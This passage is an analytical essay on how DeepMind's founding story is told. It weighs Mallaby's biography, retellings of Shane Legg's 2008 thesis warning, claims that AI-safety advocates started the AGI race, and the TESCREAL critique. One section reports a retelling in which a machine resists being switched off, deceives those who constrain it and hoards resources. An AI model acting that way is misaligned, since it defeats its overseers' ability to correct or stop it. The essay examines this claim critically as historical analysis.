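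A writer with this much access also risks adopting the subject's view. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", which is also how Hassabis sees himself. The Council on Foreign Relations repeats the line approvingly, but Mallaby works there. In a *Spectator* review, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles (2026) complained that the book had "wholeheartedly swallowed" the idea that AI will change everything and perhaps make humanity obsolete. Knowles couldn't tell whether Mallaby believed this or was livening up a dry subject. Either way, it could affect the founding story, because an author who thinks AGI may end the human race will probably give more space to an early lecture about extinction than one who thinks of it as useful software.

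Hassabis is also unusually persuasive, so a biographer who spent thirty hours with him had good reason to be careful. In TianPan.co's summary, Silver compares being recruited to Elixir with falling for a Jedi mind trick. The engineers there learned not to tell Hassabis what they couldn't do, because he wouldn't accept no, and he grew more certain of his plans as they became less realistic. Hassabis later said that "you can actually over-inspire people."

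Mallaby seems to have been willing to include unflattering material. He covers the failure of Elixir, and The Wire notes that Hassabis quietly ousted Suleyman despite disclaiming any interest in power for its own sake. Suleyman's cooperation matters more. He had fallen out with Hassabis and had no reason to protect him, so if he agreed that Hassabis was worried about AGI in 2010, that would be good evidence. His account of his own worries would be weaker evidence, because he now runs a rival laboratory and publicly says that caution is important.

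Mallaby's claim is compatible with the motives Hassabis gave him. According to TianPan.co, Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence, Legg wanted to solve it safely, and Suleyman wanted to use it quickly to improve people's lives. If so, Legg's concern for safety predated the company, but the company might still have been founded without it.

Three other books tell parts of the story. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) is a history of the researchers who revived neural networks and covers DeepMind as one of several companies. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows Hassabis and Altman and argues that their ideals gave way to the interests of the large companies that funded their work. Her argument depends on the founders having had ideals, so she has a reason to take their early ideals seriously. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is mainly about OpenAI. She compares AI companies to colonial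 empires and treats their grand missions as a way of justifying the power they accumulate. Readers who accept her comparison will be suspicious of any founder who talks of saving humanity, including Legg.

### From a thesis to a "warning siren"

Statements about the founding tend to become more dramatic as people repeat them. Legg's warning about superintelligent machines is a good example, because the original survives:

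1. In 2008, at the end of his thesis, Legg wrote that such machines might bring unprecedented wealth or some kind of nightmare, and that even a small chance of this was a reason to prepare. He didn't explain how the nightmare would come about.
2. In 2011 Kruel asked him about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI. For the first year after AI reached human level, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."
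3. In 2023 the interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast referred to blog posts that Legg wrote "when you started DeepMind, back in 2008", and said their motivation was to accelerate safety. Legg let this pass, although the company dates from 2010 and his post on funding safe AGI from 2009.
4. In 2026 TianPan.co wrote that the thesis ends "like a warning siren". In this version Legg argues that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, deceive people who tried to constrain it, and collect far more resources than it needed.

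TianPan.co makes two further changes. It turns Legg's single answer from 2011 into a series of estimates he gave "at various points", and it drops the condition that the AI was badly built, so the estimates now cover catastrophe from advanced AI in general. It also says that Hassabis, who had nothing to do with the thesis, reached "the same alarming conclusion" from a different starting point.

The added arguments resemble ones about self-protection and resources that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published in 2008 and Bostrom made widely known in 2014. Anyone who has read Omohundro or Bostrom would expect to find such arguments in a thesis on superintelligence from the same period, and could easily add them from memory. Mallaby may have made this mistake himself, or someone may have introduced it when condensing his 480-page book.

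The sentence about Hassabis is the one that matters for why DeepMind was founded, because it attributes the fear to two founders instead of one and presents it as what they had in common. But the summary describes Hassabis's philosophy in terms of information and the nature of reality, and gives no argument connecting those ideas to catastrophe.

At least one retelling exaggerates the founders' ambition rather than the fear, which also makes a better story. *Sebastian Mallaby*, a podcast episode about the book, credits DeepMind with a "2010 mission statement to achieve superintelligence by 2030". Others report that the mission was to "solve intelligence", and Hassabis has separately said that he saw the company as a twenty-year project. Somebody seems to have combined the two and replaced AGI with superintelligence.

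### A race started by the worried

Some people in the AI safety movement tell the story of the founding as a criticism of their own movement, because they think the people most afraid of AGI helped start the race to build it.

A second essay, *Book review* on the blog Millicosm, places its author in Yudkowsky's scene and calls DeepMind's founders the team that "would inaugurate the AI race". The events it describes form a chain in which people repeatedly act on a fear of AGI, and the result is another well-funded group trying to build it. Yudkowsky introduces the founders to Thiel, who funds the company. Musk invests, then boasts about his small stake to Page, which brings DeepMind to Google's attention, and Google buys it. Musk doesn't trust Google with AGI, so he helps start OpenAI. Some of its staff later leave to found Anthropic because they want a safer company.

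Legg has conceded part of this, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I think we have accelerated capabilities." He said that AlphaGo had changed some people's minds and that DeepMind could take on bigger projects than most academic groups. But he thought much of the same progress would have happened before long without DeepMind. He said that DeepMind had no part in ImageNet, the image-recognition project that drew a lot of investment into the field, and that researchers about to publish often find that somebody else has had the same idea. He also thought that DeepMind, as an AGI company with safety researchers, had made AGI safety research more respectable.

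Legg's defence is reasonable, but it weakens one of the best reasons for starting a careful company, which is to gain a lead and use it for testing. Suppose a careful team could build AGI in 2030 and everyone else would need until 2032. If the team spends both years testing, AGI arrives in 2032, as it would have without the team, but in a safer form. If the team's published results help its rivals finish in 2031, it has only one year for testing, and the rest of the world has a year less to prepare. If the rivals were always about to have the same ideas, as Legg suggests, the team never had much of a lead to use for testing.

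DeepMind published the Atari work in 2013, and Hodson says that 280 million people watched AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Whatever the founders intended, a plan that depended on having no rivals was unlikely to work after so much publicity.

Still, the story probably gives the movement too much credit. Thiel, the main early investor, wanted AGI sooner. Google and other companies were already bidding for Hinton's team in 2012, so there would have been some kind of race even if Yudkowsky had not been involved. People in a small movement may also find it easier to believe that they caused a disaster than that they made little difference.

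The *Book review* on Millicosm gives another reason for doubt. It argues that Suleyman never believed in a coming superintelligence, and that Hassabis never acted as though one was near, or he would have put more money into programs that write code and less into quantum chemistry. Hassabis made those choices in the company's later years, and he could have changed his mind since 2010. But if the review is also right about 2010, only one of DeepMind's three founders was among the worried people who started the race.

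### Hope and fear as one ideology

Critics outside the movement doubt that the fear of AGI and the ambition to build it were ever separate. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics research, and the philosopher Émile Torres made this case in 2024 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a hope of using technology to produce superior beings and an enormous future, and that they inherited this hope from twentieth-century eugenics.

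On this account, people who expect AGI to save humanity and people who expect it to end humanity both believe that everything depends on AGI. That belief benefits anyone building AGI by making them seem like the most important people alive, giving them a claim on money and trust, and making the harm that existing AI does to ordinary people look minor.

Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds. Engineers test a machine against its intended use, but an AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can say what a complete safety test would be. Legg's chicken-and-egg argument of 2011 started from a similar premise, but he concluded that researchers needed to understand AGI better first, while Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with narrower purposes.

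Legg's account of the term "AGI" gives them some support. On Google DeepMind's podcast, he said that Goertzel wanted to write a book about the old dream of a thinking machine, and that Legg suggested the name as a label for a field of study. Other people then started asking when AGI would arrive, as though it were a particular thing. Legg said that perhaps he should have defined it at the time, though he didn't regret coining it. DeepMind's founders therefore set out to build something that its enthusiasts had named before they agreed on what it was. Legg had a mathematical definition of intelligence by then, but most of the other enthusiasts did not.

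Religious language also appears in accounts of DeepMind. Besides Hassabis's remark about drawing closer to God, Knowles mentions an early investor who described the company's goal as "finding God's algorithm". Hodson thought it was almost a matter of religious belief whether the singularity would turn out to be utopia or hell. The founders did sometimes benefit from fear of AI. Musk invested in DeepMind soon after Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines, and the possibility of a dangerous AGI gave the founders an argument for keeping control of it after the sale.

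None of this shows that the fear was mistaken, because people can reach a correct belief among odd associates and can sincerely hold a belief they profit from. Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about incentives, since founders who benefit from thinking AGI all-important are unlikely to question that belief very hard.

Fear of AGI was also much less useful to the founders in 2010 than it later became. A warning about extinction would have made an unfashionable project look even sillier, and Thiel, whose money they needed, was worried about delay. Critics could reply that the warning only had to persuade a few rich people, and that it did persuade Musk. But the lunch with Musk at SpaceX came about two years after the founding, so it helps explain the company's growth rather than its origin.

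The theory also fits some of the three founders better than others. Suleyman came to AI from social work and politics. Mallaby says that Hassabis was never part of the singularity crowd, and his interest in intelligent machines goes back to playing chess as a child. Legg fits far better, because he had early ties to Goertzel and the Singularity Institute and wanted both to invent AGI and to make it safe. The safety movement's version also depends mostly on him, so the two interpretations draw on much the same evidence about him.
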